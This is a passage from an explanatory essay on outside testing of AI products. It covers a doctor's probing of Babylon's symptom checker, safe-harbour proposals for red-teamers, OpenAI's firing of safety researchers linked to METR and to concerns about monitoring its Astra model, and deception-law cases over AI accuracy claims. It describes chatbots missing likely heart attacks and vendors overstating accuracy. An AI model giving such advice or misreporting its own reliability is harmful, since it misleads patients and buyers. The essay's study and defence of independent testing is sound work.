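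Babylon Health, a British company, had no such panel. Its symptom checker was a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms and suggested possible causes and what to do. David Watkins, a cancer specialist at the Royal Marsden hospital in London, began testing it in 2017 and posted the results on Twitter under the name @DrMurphy11.

In one test, Watkins posed as a 67-year-old man who smoked 20 cigarettes a day and had pain in the centre of his chest while resting. The chatbot suggested gastritis, an inflamed stomach, and didn't flag a possible heart problem, The BMJ reported. When Watkins repeated the test on the BBC programme Newsnight in February 2020, the chatbot advised seeing a GP within six hours. A cardiologist on the programme confirmed that a heart attack was far more likely than the chatbot's suggestions, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health fires back at critic @DrMurphy11*.

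Babylon responded with a press release in which it called Watkins a "troll". The company said he had spent hundreds of hours running about 2,400 tests and had posted more than 6,000 "misleading attacks", but that only about 100 of the tests had raised any concern. Lovett reported in *Chatbot Babylon fires back at Twitter critic* that Babylon also published details of his searches, which drew criticism on privacy grounds.

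A hundred concerns in 2,400 tests is about 4%, but this is a poor measure of how safe the chatbot was. Watkins told Pulse that he had entered both warning signs of serious illness and everyday problems such as colds (*Babylon launches ‘troll’ attack on doctor who tested AI app*). If 2,000 of the tests were for minor complaints and all 100 failures were among the other 400, the failure rate in that group would be 25%. Because the rate depends on the mix of cases, his tests also couldn't show how often real patients got bad advice. One test is still enough to show that a particular fault exists if other people can repeat it. The useful reply would have been for Babylon to publish what the chatbot told the smoker before and after a repair.

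Babylon denied significant errors and said it had fixed any issues immediately. According to Prospect, it did refine the chatbot, but Watkins said some flaws he had pointed out in 2017 were still there in 2020. MedCity News later reviewed anonymous emails to Watkins in which former employees said the technology could harm patients.

Watkins had also complained to two British regulators since 2017. But the medicines regulator had never regulated the checker as a diagnostic tool, LSE notes, and Babylon maintained that it offered information, not diagnoses. By late 2020 the regulator was reclassifying Babylon's products and investigating how the company was run. In December it wrote to Watkins about its own concerns, according to All Global News. His complaints had some effect, but only after three years and a television programme. Babylon sold shares in New York in 2021 and collapsed in 2023,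 mainly because it ran out of money.

### Protecting people who test without permission

Watkins at least kept his access to the chatbot. To find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a researcher has to try to make it do so, which the company's terms of use may forbid. The company can then close her account or, in the worst case, threaten to sue. In 2023 the image-generation company Midjourney suspended the artist Reid Southen, who was testing whether its software reproduced stills from films. He opened another account to continue, and Midjourney suspended that one too.

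Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for outside researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow reasonable rules, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting a fault before publishing it. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend those researchers' accounts for their research. Companies could ask universities or another independent body to vet researchers in advance, or let an independent reviewer hear appeals against suspensions.

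Several developers already protected people who looked for security holes, but often not people who did other research, such as testing for bias or harmful advice. Some companies also kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues object to this because a company has an interest in doubting the motives of someone who has just embarrassed it.

Companies mainly worry that people with bad intentions could pose as researchers. Vetting reduces that risk but may exclude a doctor like Watkins, who tests products in the evenings and has no research grant. An appeals process would suit him better because the reviewer could look at what he had done. But it would be slower, and a tester might lose access just as a new product launched.

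In a follow-up paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting faults, company programmes that accept reports of more than security problems, and a coordinating centre that would pass each report to everyone affected. The centre would help when many products share a model. If a general model underestimates a worsening asthma attack, a dozen health apps built on it may do the same, and a researcher who has tested one of them can't be expected to find the others.

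None of this requires a company to fix anything. Neither safe harbour would have protected Watkins from a hostile press release or the publication of his searches. A company that adopts a safe harbour could easily also promise not to publish testers' data.

### The employees who talk to evaluators

Invited evaluators depend on the company's own staff to explain its systems and find the right records. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, first reported on 1 October 2026, therefore also matters to outsiders. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR's own investigation, published in August. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed programmes for the safety team.

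Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her the access for recruiting and hadn't acted on her request to remove it. Balesni said he believed all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

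In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or limiting what outside evaluators could see.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the firings to METR.

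The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Korbak bases his account of the reason on what he says he heard in a meeting, and OpenAI hasn't said which rules the three broke or how. Both could be partly right, since an employee can break a rule on confidential information while doing work the company assigned.

The effect on other staff depends less on who is right, because an employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe and will probably say less in all of them. OpenAI could reduce this problem by stating in writing what staff may tell evaluators and by letting someone outside the company review dismissals connected with that work. California's new whistleblower protections would offer limited help, because they cover reports to officials and within the company, not conversations with a private evaluator.

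OpenAI continued to work with METR. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, with protocols that cover discussions with employees and publication. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the promise, but welcomed it because the evaluators were credible and OpenAI had let them in voluntarily.

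### How a voluntary claim becomes enforceable

Laws against deceptive business practices apply even to claims that a company publishes voluntarily. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against such practices, and every state has a similar law. Under the FTC's test, a practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so an unsupported claim can break the law even if it turns out to be true.

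If the sepsis company advertises that its tool catches 95% of cases when its own tests found 80%, a regulator could act. No law required the company to publish a figure, but this one is false and would influence a hospital's decision. The best-of-ten example is harder. If the company truthfully reports its best result from ten hospitals but presents it as typical, leaving out the other nine could itself be deceptive. A regulator would have to find out about the other tests, which it can do by demanding the company's records.

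The FTC has brought cases like this over AI. In 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing found 53% on general writing. Workado settled and agreed to stop making accuracy claims without evidence. The outside test helped make the advertising a legal problem, which a critic like Watkins could not do alone.

The clearest example in health involves Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells generative AI software to summarise patients' records for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals were giving the company patients' data in real time. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a statement that the AI has made up, such as an allergy that isn't in the patient's record.

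In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces under the state's deceptive trade practices law. His office alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had stated its rate accurately. It paid no penalty, and no court ruled on whether the figure was accurate, so the settlement doesn't prove it was false.

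Such a low rate would be hard to prove. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur in fewer than one in 100,000 summaries, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If a clinician took three minutes over each, that would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. Software could do much of the checking, but the result would depend on how many errors the software missed.

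For five years, if Pieces advertises a figure like this, it must either explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor substantiate it. It must also tell customers about its products' training data, intended uses, known limitations and foreseeable risks to patients. Some of these disclosures resemble the federal source attributes. A deception case can therefore create a new duty to disclose, though only for the company that settles.

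The FTC's current inquiry could reach much larger companies. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). According to Axios, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

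A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean that either company has deceived anyone. The reported demands don't focus on medical claims. But the same power would let the FTC ask for the starting rate behind OpenAI's 71% fall in flagged factual problems, if it had reason to think the figure misled people. The FTC could also examine a broken promise, such as a company suing a researcher covered by its published safe harbour.

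### Accuracy or silence

The threat of legal action should make published claims more accurate, but it could also lead companies to publish fewer of them. Deception law punishes false and misleading statements much more readily than silence, so a regulator has very little to challenge if a company says nothing about its error rate.

In the earlier example of sepsis tools rated from 0 to 100, companies that scored below 20 published nothing when publishing cost 10. If legal checks and the risk of a lawsuit raised the cost to 15, companies that scored below 30 would publish nothing, which adds another tenth of the market. That loss is worth accepting if the penalty for lying lets buyers trust what the remaining companies publish.

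Vague claims may be a bigger danger than silence. American courts generally treat boasts such as "industry-leading accuracy" as puffery, praise too vague for a reasonable customer to rely on. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a vendor to replace a specific accuracy figure with a phrase like that. The vendor would keep most of the marketing benefit, but the hospital would lose a claim it could have tested.

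Honest admissions carry a different legal risk. A vendor that reports that its tool misses 20% of sepsis cases is fairly safe from an accusation of deception, but a patient's lawyer could use the figure to argue that the vendor knew the tool was dangerous. Legislators could reduce this risk by protecting good-faith estimates published with their method and margin of error. California's SB 53 already has a similar protection for statements about catastrophic risk that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

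The Pieces settlement gives the company a helpful incentive because it can keep advertising error rates if it explains or audits them. But its rivals may have concluded that it is safer not to mention an error rate at all. Nobody seems to have checked. Researchers could compare archived copies of vendors' websites from before and after September 2024 to see whether error rates disappeared, became vaguer or gained an explanation.

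Deception law works best alongside a duty to publish, because a company then can't escape liability by saying nothing. For predictive tools in certified hospital software, that duty ends on 28 December 2026. After that, a vendor could face an investigation for publishing a false error rate for children, but will usually be safe if it measures the rate and withholds it, unless a customer asks.
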